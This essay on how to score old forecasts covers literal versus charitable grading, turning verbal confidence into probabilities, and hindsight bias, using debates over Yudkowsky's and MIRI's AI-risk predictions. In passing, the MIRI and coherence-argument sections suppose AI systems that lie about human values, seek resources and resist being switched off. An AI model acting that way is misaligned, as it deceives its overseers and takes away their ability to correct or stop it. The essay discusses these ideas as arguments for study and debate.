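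The same commenter thought Arb had graded another claim too generously. Heinlein had predicted that "a giant radar net", run by an electronic brain, would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb had marked this correct, apparently because autopilots and an airborne military command post existed. The commenter took Heinlein to mean that a central computer would fly the planes, which no computer does. Arb accepted the point, changed the grade to "ambiguous" and paid a $10 reward. The commenter still considered the prediction a plain miss and had good evidence, because Heinlein wrote in 1980 that such a system "ought to be built".

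In both cases, reading more of Heinlein's own text did the most to settle what he meant. The extra text counted against him both times, but the method doesn't guarantee that. An author's later comment is useful evidence if it counts against him, as Heinlein's did in 1980, but much weaker evidence if it helps him.

### The "brain in a box in a basement"

Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a passage from the 2008 debate with Hanson as the median scenario Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky said that when "we try to visualize how all this is likely to go down", he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", with a small team building an AI that rewrites itself.

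The wording supports two readings. "Likely to go down" reads as a forecast. "Tend to visualize" is weaker, and Yudkowsky added that he had borrowed the scenario's name from someone else because he loved it. He did not call the scenario a median, and strictly it cannot be one, since only quantities such as dates or team sizes have medians. It could be the scenario he found most likely, which is a weaker claim than saying it would probably happen. If someone gives a 40% chance that a small team builds the first such AI, 35% that a large company does and 25% that a government does, the small team is the most likely builder, but there is still a 60% chance that it won't be the first.

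Asking which details the speaker's argument needed can help a scorer decide which ones to grade. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky argued that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain does not look very complicated compared with an operating system, and that a small change in brain architecture explains the gulf between humans and chimpanzees. These arguments support the view that a few insights matter more than huge amounts of computing power and data, which is what he and Hanson were debating, but they don't require the work to happen in a basement. It therefore seems fair to hold Yudkowsky to a small team with modest computing power as his leading expectation, and unfair to grade him on the location.

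The argument over "twenty orders of magnitude" is about a number. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky, when pressed, suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by that much in little more than a week once an AI had nanotechnology. Twenty orders of magnitude is a factor of 10²⁰. But Hanson had brought up the number, as Garfinkel explained in a footnote that gives the reply in full. Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right", except perhaps for the tail end, after the AI has nanotechnology. He then offered his own sequence:

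1. "Some number of years" to bring the AI to a critical point.
2. An improvement of two to six orders of magnitude from there to nanotechnology.
3. "Some more orders of magnitude after that."

Yudkowsky's answer commits him to much less than Garfinkel's main text suggests. He rejected the figure as a description of the whole process and allowed it only for the last stage. He gave no duration even for his own range, and "improvement" could refer to the AI's abilities or to the economy. Garfinkel said in the footnote that he did not take the figure for a median or the product of deep reflection, but that the prediction would still be very extreme with a lower number and some delay. He is right if the range refers to economic output, since a hundredfold rise over ten years would mean growth of about 58% a year, and a millionfold rise about 300% a year. Still, a scorer should grade Yudkowsky's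 answer, not the number in his opponent's question.

Answers in a debate are a poor guide to a speaker's central view. Shah's draft summary of a discussion between Yudkowsky and Ngo described Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people not to call anything his main argument unless he had done so himself, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions.

### What MIRI's old essays predicted

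Barnett's 2023 post concerned a whole body of writing, including Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". In the essay, someone tries to save their mother from a burning building by wishing only that she get farther from its centre, so she may come out horribly burned. A safe wish would have to include everything else the person cares about, such as her health. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and it mostly did what users meant, some people argued that MIRI should admit that aligning AI with human values was easier than MIRI had thought. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares disagreed. In Barnett's summary, their position was that they had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

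Barnett argued that this left out a task between understanding and caring:

- The AI understands what people value.
- People have a usable function, which tells them how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
- The AI adopts those values as its own goals.

An AI could understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding does not by itself give people a function for judging outcomes. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values and had always expected that making it care about them would be hard. But he claimed that MIRI had also presented the function as hard to get. People could now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good, and it usually gave a sensible answer.

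A good deal of text supported him. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" for fictional AI. The first difficulty Soares named was that Mickey's instructions omitted other things Mickey cared about. Soares also divided the critical work into designing a process that learns the right values and connecting the AI's decisions to the result of that process.

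MIRI's side replied that Barnett had missed a step in the argument. They said MIRI's writers had stressed the complexity of wishes because a complex target is harder to put into an AI's preferences than a simple one, not because an AI would find it hard to predict. MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports this, since it warned that a system able to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them. The agenda also called it implausible that anyone could write out people's intentions in machine-readable form, and proposed that AI learn them from data. GPT-4 did learn from data, so it does not refute the agenda's exact wording.

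Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early, before it matched people in general scientific ability. Barnett guessed that this expectation explained the older texts. If AI learns language only just before it becomes dangerous, its understanding comes too late to help people specify its goals. On this reading, "hard" in those texts meant "hard to do in time", and the error was about the order of events.

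The quotations support Barnett about the usable function, at least on their plain meaning. MIRI's defence shows only that nobody there predicted an AI unable to understand people, and Barnett had begun his post by asking readers not to attribute that view to MIRI. It is less clear whether GPT-4 settles the matter. One reader objected that training on human feedback had taught it which answers people approve of when asked, and that the old problem could return in a system that pursues its goals much harder. MIRI's record should therefore omit "an AI will not understand human values". The prediction that "a usable function will be hard to get" should count as at least a partial miss on the plain reading, and as unresolved if it was only about an AI's preferences.

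A year later, Barnett wrote that he stood by the content but had been careless with his language. He restated his point, saying that many writers on LessWrong around 2015 feared an AI would follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually follow what users mean. A reviewer of the post, more impatient with MIRI, argued that someone who reads the essays for the first time in 2024 knows better what is in them than someone who remembers them from 2008. That seems right about the contents. An author may still know best what he meant, but a scorer cannot check that, and readers at the time had only the words.

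### The case for charity and the case for literalness

The main argument for charity is that a scorer wants to know how well someone understood the world, and the wording of a prediction captures only part of that understanding. Marking Heinlein right because satellites flew would credit him with foresight about something he was not discussing. Literal grading also rewards vague claims, such as Kurzweil's forecast that translation would be of "much higher quality" by 2019. Luu had to accept it because almost any progress since 1999 would have made it true.

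There is no clear limit, however, to how charitable a reading can be. The designer Buckminster Fuller predicted an accounting system that would measure wealth in terms of energy, and some admirers say he foresaw Bitcoin because mining it uses energy. According to Luu, Bitcoin does not come close to the system Fuller described. Graders also tend to be more charitable to people they already like, and forecasters are generous to themselves. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He later denied ever making "predictions".

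Literal grading is easier to repeat and leaves less room for favouritism. It is also fair in an important way, because the forecaster chose the words and people may have acted on them. A writer who gains attention with a striking claim should not be allowed to replace it with a mild one when it fails. But Luu's appeals to "spirit" show that even a grader who tries to be literal ends up interpreting.

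### Scoring under both readings

The best compromise is to score each claim twice and report the range. The scorer first writes out a literal and a charitable version, each clear enough to grade. Both should be readings that an informed person could have taken from the surrounding text at the time. This rules out reading Bitcoin into Fuller's words, or treating a number that Hanson proposed as Yudkowsky's own estimate. The same rules apply to every forecaster, and to apparent successes and failures alike.

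The two totals alone can hide much of the disagreement. Suppose a record has 20 claims, of which 6 are true on both readings and 8 are false on both. Another 4 are true only on the charitable reading, and 2 are true only on the literal one, like "cables are disappearing". The scores are:

Literal: (6 + 2)/20 = 40%

Charitable: (6 + 4)/20 = 50%

A hostile grader who picks the worse reading each time would report 6/20, or 30%, while a friendly grader who picks the better one would report 12/20, or 60%. The scorer should report the full range and publish both grades for every claim so that readers can see where the range comes from.

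Two forecasters can sometimes be ranked even when their score ranges overlap. If one scores 50% under a literal reading and 80% under a charitable one, and the other scores 40% and 60%, the first does better under both readings. The order would reverse only if a grader read the first forecaster literally and the second charitably. If the ranking depends on which reading is applied to both, the result is uncertain and the scorer should say so.

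Some statements, possibly including the basement scenario, can be read as either predictions or illustrations. The choice of reading changes the number of claims as well as the number of hits. If a forecaster has five hits among ten claims, removing one miss because it was only an illustration raises the score from 50% to 56% (five of nine). Removing it is legitimate only if the scorer would also have removed it had it come true.

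## Turning verbal confidence into probabilities

After settling what a prediction meant, a scorer may also need to know how sure the forecaster was. Garfinkel accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence, and to test that charge a scorer has to compare the confidence Yudkowsky expressed with the share of his claims that came true. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a forecaster who is right half the time. That is a bad result if the forecaster was 90% confident, but perfect calibration if they were 50% confident. If the forecaster used only words, the scorer has to get the confidence figure from somewhere else.

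### What readers take "probably" to mean

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had agreed the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff then asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had been thinking of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the planning staff had assumed something much lower. He then asked the other board members, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

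Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five grades of likelihood to ranges of odds. He called the colleagues who resisted it "poets" and those like himself "mathematicians". One of the poets accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss the meaning of a carefully chosen word.

At about the same time, David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 of the policy officers who read their work. He counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

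| Expression | Kent's range | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 87–99% | 90% | 99% |
| Highly likely | 87–99% | 90% | 80% |
| Probable, probably | 63–87% | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 70% | 83% |
| We believe | 63–87% | 70% | 55% |
| Possibly | No odds | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | Not to be used | 60% | 49% |

"Probably" and "likely" therefore carry some information, but "possibly" and "we believe" carry very little. Even this agreement is loose, since a band of 20 points is wide and the policy officers consistently gave lower odds than the analysts. Wark's respondents also worked in offices that used these words every day, and agreement can be much worse elsewhere. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1983 study by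 Beyth-Marom in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. People who write about AI have no office style guide, so a scorer cannot simply apply Kent's table to their essays.

### How much the number matters

Wark defined "highly likely" as 75% to 95%, but did not ask about the similar phrase "very likely". Suppose a forecaster calls an event "very likely", and one reader takes this to mean 0.80 and another 0.95. The table shows the Brier score and a log penalty in bits, which is the negative of the log score, using base 2 instead of the natural logarithm. A 50% forecast has a log penalty of one bit whether or not the event happens.

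| Reading | Brier score if the event fails | Log penalty if it fails | Brier score if it happens | Log penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.3 bits | 0.04 | 0.32 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 4.3 bits | 0.0025 | 0.07 bits |

The higher reading raises the forecaster's Brier score a lot after a miss and lowers it only slightly after a hit. Over many predictions, the two effects partly cancel. If the forecaster calls ten events very likely and eight of them happen, the average Brier score is 0.16 when "very likely" is read as 80% and 0.18 when it is read as 95%. But the forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 80% and overconfident by 15 percentage points at 95%. The choice of number can therefore determine whether a forecaster is judged overconfident while barely affecting the average score.

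A scorer who chooses a number separately for each claim can distort the result more. Reading the eight hits as 0.95 and the two misses as 0.80 improves the average score to 0.13, and doing the reverse worsens it to 0.21. Forecasters may also reinterpret their own phrases this way without noticing. Lehner and colleagues expected people to remember "fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it did not. A scorer should therefore fix the number for each phrase before looking at outcomes.

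### Asking readers for the number

Lehner and colleagues developed a method that takes the choice away from the scorer. It has four steps:

1. The researchers list every unconditional claim about the future in a document. They keep the original wording, even where it is very vague.
2. Several readers receive the list and the whole document. For each claim they write down the probability that they think the document conveys, setting aside their own opinion. They may leave a claim blank. If the document gives no time period, the researchers supply one. The researchers then average the answers.
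3. Other people decide whether each event happened. These raters are subject experts or professional document researchers, and they work separately. They see only a list of events in the past tense, without the document or the readers' numbers.
4. The researchers score the averages exactly as they would score probabilities that a forecaster had stated.

They tried this on 14 documents about international politics, mostly from the private intelligence companies Stratfor and Jane's, along with two American National Intelligence Estimates. Six people at the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, were the readers. The three who read everything had long experience in intelligence or national policy. The documents contained 237 claims. The raters settled 187 of them, finding 115 true and 72 false.

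For example, a 2007 estimate on Iraq described outside actors as "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Two of the three readers put the probability of this claim at 80% and 85%, and the third left it blank. A rater judged that outside actors had been a major driver, so the forecast missed by 0.83. The estimate also described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers put the probability that Turkey would succeed at 70%, 30% and 50%, perhaps differing because the phrase describes determination and doesn't forecast success. The raters disagreed about whether Turkey had succeeded, and the claim was not scored.

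The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 on the 201 claims that all three answered. But some readers judged every document to be more confident than other readers did. One reader's average probability was 71% and another's was 62%, a gap big enough to change whether a forecaster looks well calibrated or overconfident. Averaging several readers reduces this problem, though three is a small number.

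The averaged probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. Of the 51 claims at around 90%, the raters judged 41 true, or 80%. The average distance between probability and outcome was 0.356, which looks poor given that always answering 50% would score 0.50. Lehner and colleagues gave this figure little weight because the documents mostly covered hard questions and events that their writers thought likely. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 75% would score 0.375. The same forecaster could cut that to 0.25 by always saying 100%, so the measure also rewards exaggeration, and the Brier or log score is a better choice for scoring inferred probabilities.

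Readers gave their numbers for 11 of the documents after the forecast period had ended, when they might already have known the outcomes, and for the other three at its start. Calibration was about the same in both groups, with average errors of 12 and 13 points. This is mildly reassuring, but the two groups contained different forecasts. Lehner and colleagues did not claim that the result generalizes, and they advised future researchers to include some readers who know nothing about the subject.

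### Whether readers recover the author's confidence

Readers' numbers can be well calibrated without matching what the authors had in mind. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, argued that such a mismatch need not matter. In their view, if readers' numbers cluster tightly, the average fairly reflects the text, whatever its authors intended, and if the numbers vary widely, the text did not make a meaningful forecast. This seems right for a scorer, who is grading public statements, but it works only if readers can set aside their own opinions.

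Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, doubted that readers can reliably infer a report's forecasts from its wording. Stastny and Lehner had asked five analysts about 99 questions drawn from 41 intelligence reports. For each question, the analysts gave their own forecast, then read the report and inferred its forecast. Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between the two sets of forecasts. Across the five analysts, the accuracy of their own forecasts correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect measured the readers' skill at forecasting.

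That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Competent readers and competent reports should often agree, which would produce some correlation without any bias. The 0.98 comes from only five people, who did not all answer the same questions, so anyone with harder questions would have done worse on both measures. But asking readers for their own forecast first was a mistake, because it made them think of one number just before they needed a different one. The 2012 study had avoided this. Anyone who applies the method to AI should also recruit readers who disagree about AI risk and check whether the two groups infer different numbers from the same essay.

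For comparison, Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts assigned the probabilities themselves in internal drafts, subject to their managers' approval, and left them out of the finished reports. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The analysts were underconfident, and their calibration improved when Mandel and Barnes replaced forecasts of 75% with 90% and forecasts of 90% with 100%.

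About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because the analysts had written "could" or "might". Counting these as 50% worsened the average Brier score to 0.097, which is still very good.

The Canadian forecasts and the 187 inferred ones were about equally well calibrated, but the Canadian analysts' own probabilities were much better at separating events that happened from events that did not. They scored 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the inferred probabilities scored 0.28. Part of this gap may exist because the writers knew more than they conveyed in words. But the two sets of forecasts also came from different documents, and 61% of the inferred probabilities fell between 0.7 and 0.9, which leaves little room for separation.

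Researchers could run a much better test with the Canadian files by having readers infer probabilities from the finished reports and comparing them with the analysts' own numbers, but neither study did this. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) did translate verbal probabilities into numbers for 2,013 forecasts, and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. That is encouraging for professional analysts but is weak evidence about essayists. Open Philanthropy wanted to see more validation of Lehner's method before relying on it, and that caution still makes sense for predictions about AI.

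### Kahn and Wiener's "very likely"

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. For example, computers became pervasive in business, but people did not learn to hibernate for months.

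In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tried to work out how confident the book's two authors had been. *The Year 2000* says that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood", and that the authors "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90-95% of the innovations to arrive, or that they agreed with 90-95% of the opinions, each of which gave an innovation a "great likelihood" of perhaps 65% to 90%.

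Muehlhauser preferred the first reading because of the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the 100 innovations had a probability above 83%.

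This is good evidence for high confidence, but it does not establish 90% to 95%. Two lists can overlap at the edges even if one is clearly more likely on the whole, and a figure such as 85% would fit the passage as well. The charge of overconfidence does not depend on the exact number. Even if Kahn and Wiener agreed with only 90 of the estimates, took each to mean 65% and gave the other ten no chance, they should have expected 58 or 59 successes, but they got about 45. Giving every item 92.5% would produce an average Brier score of 0.47, and 65% would produce 0.29. Both are worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

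This suggests a cautious rule for other records. A scorer can call a forecaster overconfident if the hit rate is clearly below the lowest probability a fair reader could take from the words. If the hit rate is below the highest such probability but not the lowest, the scorer should report that whether the forecaster was overconfident depends on how the words are read. The rule also requires that the claims be chosen fairly.

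Karnofsky drew a different lesson from the same result. He accepted that past forecasters were often overconfident, but suspected this was partly because their circles did not expect people to state uncertainty in numbers. He thought a hit rate of 40% to 50% on interesting predictions still showed some foresight. He therefore did not ask Arb to judge how confident Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had been. That choice is reasonable for finding out whether long-range prediction is possible at all, but it means Arb's hit rates cannot show whether any of the three was overconfident.

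### Musk's own figure

*How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, an article by Greenberg and Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, based its confidence estimate on a statement by Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The article examined 43 of his predictions with explicit or implied deadlines that had already passed. Seven (16%) had come true on time. Musk had written in 2024 that he generally aims for the date by which he has an even chance of being right, so half of his predictions will be late. Greenberg and Travis M. therefore put his average confidence at about 50% and called him extremely overconfident.

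Musk's figure is lower than most readers would infer from his wording. In 2014 he said he was "confident" that within a year a Tesla would drive from a motorway's on-ramp to its exit without the driver touching any controls. Greenberg and Travis M. remarked that an unqualified public prediction normally implies a probability above 50%, since otherwise the speaker thinks it will probably fail. Musk also gave his explanation years after many of the predictions, when he had a reason to make them sound tentative.

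But using the lower figure makes the result more convincing, because Musk falls far short even of that. If 43 independent predictions each had a 50% chance, seven or fewer would come true about once in 220,000 tries. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because 27 of the predictions concern Tesla or SpaceX and may share the same causes of delay. The Brier score would not reveal this shortfall, because 50% forecasts always average 0.25, whatever the outcomes. If his words meant 90%, the average would be 0.68.

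### Personal models and considered beliefs

A forecaster's real betting odds may differ even from a number that every reader agrees on. For this reason, Ngo objected to judging confidence by tone. He distinguished a person's personal credence, the probability given by their own model of the world, from their all-things-considered credence, which also allows for the views of people who disagree.

Suppose a researcher's own model gives an event a 90% chance, but equally able colleagues say 10%. Weighting both views equally gives an all-things-considered probability of 50%. If the event doesn't happen, a researcher who published the 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81, while one with the same model who published the 50% gets 0.25. Ngo feared that this would create a vicious circle in which people defer to those who already defer to others, and original thinkers lose their influence.

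The main reply is that readers act on what a forecaster says and cannot see adjustments the forecaster makes in private. Shah gave an example of how much the number can matter. If AI is 99.99% likely to destroy humanity, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, so work on it loses nearly all its value. If the chance is under 50%, that work loses less than half its value. Shah had heard second-hand that 99.99% was Yudkowsky's estimate. He allowed that people might have misremembered it, or that Yudkowsky might have been leaving out "miracles", in which case it was not an all-things-considered figure.

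Forecasters can avoid the problem by saying which kind of number they are giving. If they did so at the time, a scorer should respect the label and compare the number with other people's personal credences. Without a label, it seems fair to grade the statement as an ordinary reader would have understood it. A label added only after the prediction has failed should not change the grade. A forecaster's conduct is limited evidence of the probability they had in mind. Yudkowsky's years of work on the dangers of nanotechnology show that he took them seriously, but even a 10% chance of extinction would have justified that work.

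## Hindsight bias and judging the reasons given at the time

People who score old predictions usually know how things turned out, and an outcome tends to look more foreseeable once it is known. This can distort the score even if they chose the claims fairly and read them carefully. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Yudkowsky himself described it in the LessWrong post *Hindsight bias*. A scorer can try to avoid it by asking whether the forecaster had good reasons at the time, as Garfinkel did in some of his examples, but the answer depends heavily on what the scorer believes about AI.

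### The founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first, 367 students in Israel read short accounts of real but unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students were not told how the event ended. The rest were split into four groups, and each group's account included an added sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so most of these students received a false report.

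These are the average probabilities for the Gurkha campaign, from groups of 20 students:

| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 comparisons that Fischhoff made across four events, an outcome seemed more likely to students who thought it had happened. Their probability estimates were 10.8 percentage points higher on average, and the odds roughly doubled.

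The reports also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the Gurkha account was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version of the experiment, students rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they had read that the British won, 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.28 if they had not been told the outcome.

Some of this change could be reasonable, because outcomes teach people about the world. Fischhoff imagined a judge who has seen four such campaigns, two of them won by the Gurkhas. After another Gurkha victory, the judge should put the Gurkhas' chances above 50%. But his second experiment ruled out this defence. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their probabilities for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed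 how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Students who had been told an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Trying to ignore the outcome therefore helped very little, as did trying to imagine what other people had thought.

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied how people remember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 84% of those asked after three to six months remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The remembered forecasts were also better than the real ones. Many events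 that people had called very unlikely did take place, but people remembered calling almost none of them very unlikely.

A forecaster's memory is therefore poor evidence of past confidence. Garfinkel's fourth example relies on Yudkowsky's recollection that he put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. If that memory has drifted towards his later near-certainty, his actual estimate was lower and the charge of overconfidence is weaker. It may not have drifted, because the people in the Nixon study were remembering forecasts of events that had already been settled, and the question of doom is still open.

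Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a related problem, outcome bias, in 1988. They told people about decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate, including the risks the doctor knew about, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. People rated the same decision lower if the patient died. Unlike hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more likely than it was, outcome bias can lower a grade even when everybody knows what the probability was. A scorer who tries to grade only the reasoning is therefore still susceptible to it.

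### How large the bias is

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect size of 0.60. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than about 73% of those who don't. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in their main comparison. Their pooled estimate was 0.12, which lowers the 73% to about 55%. The other failed attempt, a 2024 study by Pinto, reports its result in almost the same words, so both may be based on the same data.

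*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats the bias in general as better established, citing evidence from laboratories, clinical diagnosis, patent disputes and courts. It reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them to reconstruct past perspectives "might help". The bias seems real but too variable for a scorer to correct by subtracting a fixed amount.

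### Obvious hits and foolish misses

Suppose an informed reader in 2005 would have given a claim about AI a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If knowing the outcome doubles the odds people assign to it, as in Fischhoff's first experiment, the claim will seem to have had odds of 2 to 4, or a 33% chance, once it comes true. If it fails, the odds against it will double to 8 to 1, and it will seem to have had an 11% chance. The claim looks three times as likely after a success as after a failure, so its author gets too little credit for being right and too much blame for being wrong.

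In the comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo said he thought hindsight bias made it hard for people to realise how much worse than Yudkowsky they would have been at inventing the arguments for AI risk, and how many foolish things they would have said in his position.

Fischhoff's experiments support this only indirectly, because they measured how likely events seemed, not how hard ideas were to invent. No one yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but by 2022 many researchers had come to accept the arguments. An argument probably feels more obvious once one's colleagues believe it, but Fischhoff did not test that.

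Old texts are better evidence for Ngo's claim. One commenter pointed to a mailing-list exchange from December 1998, in which Yudkowsky argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally. This idea became central to the case for AI risk, and it was evidently not obvious in 1998 even to Yudkowsky. The exchange supports Ngo's claim about the difficulty, but it also means Bostrom deserves some of the credit.

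When Yudkowsky forecast transformative nanotechnology by 2010, he gave 2013 in the same passage as the then-current estimate of Eric Drexler, the best-known authority on the subject. Drexler's date makes the forecast, which looks absurd now, seem much less eccentric. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky and Drexler had been overconfident about the timing to roughly the same degree. He added, rightly, that deferring to someone else who was also wrong does not excuse a wrong answer, so the forecast is still a miss.

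### Whether a belief was justified

Garfinkel wanted a track record to cover whether predictions seemed justified as well as whether they came true. This is attractive for AI, where many of the most important claims have no outcome yet. It also works well in simple cases. One commenter observed that somebody who gives a coin a 99.9999999% chance of landing heads is reasoning badly even if it does land heads. Everyone can see the mistake because everyone agrees on the right probability.

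Without that agreement, graders fall back on their own opinions. Commenters under Garfinkel's post also argued about Yudkowsky's near-certainty that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. On this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. No experiment had settled whether the interpretation was correct. A former physicist who shared the view thought Yudkowsky deserved more credit for being so sure of it. Another commenter thought nobody could justify so much confidence even if the view was right, partly because a better theory might replace quantum mechanics.

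The dispute over Garfinkel's fourth example, the early case for AI risk, was similar. He thought the main gap in that case was its reliance on a very sudden takeoff, a jump from modest to overwhelming AI abilities. Habryka found the arguments "pretty tight" and could not recall any text that made a fast takeoff a necessary premise.

Garfinkel replied by citing Yudkowsky's 2016 exchange with Caplan, which lists "rapid capability gain and large capability differences" as one of three premises. Habryka then agreed that a takeoff of between a week and ten years was a core premise, but he thought it mattered little whether it took a week or a year.

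Yudkowsky's wording in 2016 was more cautious than Garfinkel's description suggests. He wrote that there could be very rapid gains in AI ability, large differences in ability, "or some mixture of the two". A serious possibility is enough to support his conclusion that unfriendly AI was a critical problem to solve. The passage is therefore weak evidence that he was overconfident, and he wrote it some years after the period Garfinkel was criticising.

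The texts could narrow the disagreement about what the argument said, but not about how strong it was. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, while Habryka put the chance of doom above 50%. Accordingly, Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's old figure of 50% was too high for the arguments behind it, and Habryka thought it was probably too low. A grade from either of them would mostly reflect the grader's own view of AI risk.

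Hindsight can also affect how people judge past arguments. Garfinkel saw the later publication of arguments for a slow takeoff as a sign that earlier authors had left possible objections unanswered. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky may have considered such objections long before anyone published them, and that Yudkowsky found the new ones obviously invalid. Another commenter asked why, in that case, Yudkowsky had not been able to convince Christiano, who had made some of the new objections.

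It seems fairer to ask how an author dealt with objections that were already in print. Hanson raised the importance of computing power and data in the 2008 debate, so a scorer can check how Yudkowsky answered him. An objection that first appeared ten years later should count for much less. A scorer may feel that a careful author would have thought of it anyway, but hindsight distorts that kind of judgement.

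### The coherence arguments

Garfinkel's fifth example concerns a more technical argument. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with B, it will pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It then has B again and is three pennies poorer. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that if an agent's preferences between gambles avoid circles like this one and meet a few other conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a numerical quantity called utility.

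Shah objected to one way of getting from this theorem to AI risk:

1. An intelligent AI will satisfy the conditions better than people do.
2. It will therefore look to people as if it is maximising a utility function.
3. A system that maximises a utility function will want resources and will resist being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.
4. The result is catastrophe.

The third step does not follow from the second, because the theorem places almost no limit on what the utility function can be about. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to twitching, and it has no use for resources. Shah wrote that, as far as he knew, anyone who had spent about an hour on his objection basically agreed with it.

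He had more sympathy for a second version of the argument. People will build AI systems to achieve things, and these systems will probably work by combining beliefs about the world with separate goals. If the goals are bad, the systems will seek resources and resist control for the same reasons as before. This version relies on an expectation about what people will build, which does not follow from the theorem alone.

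Garfinkel had assumed that Yudkowsky's 2016 introductory talk contained the concise arguments Yudkowsky thought strongest. Shah thought the talk could be read as either version, though similar rhetoric had once led him to the first. Habryka, who had spent more than five hours looking into the question, said that nobody at MIRI had argued for the first version and that the real case rested on competition and economic efficiency. Bensinger called Garfinkel's verdict "completely wrong" and cited the researcher Katja Grace, who argues that coherence creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

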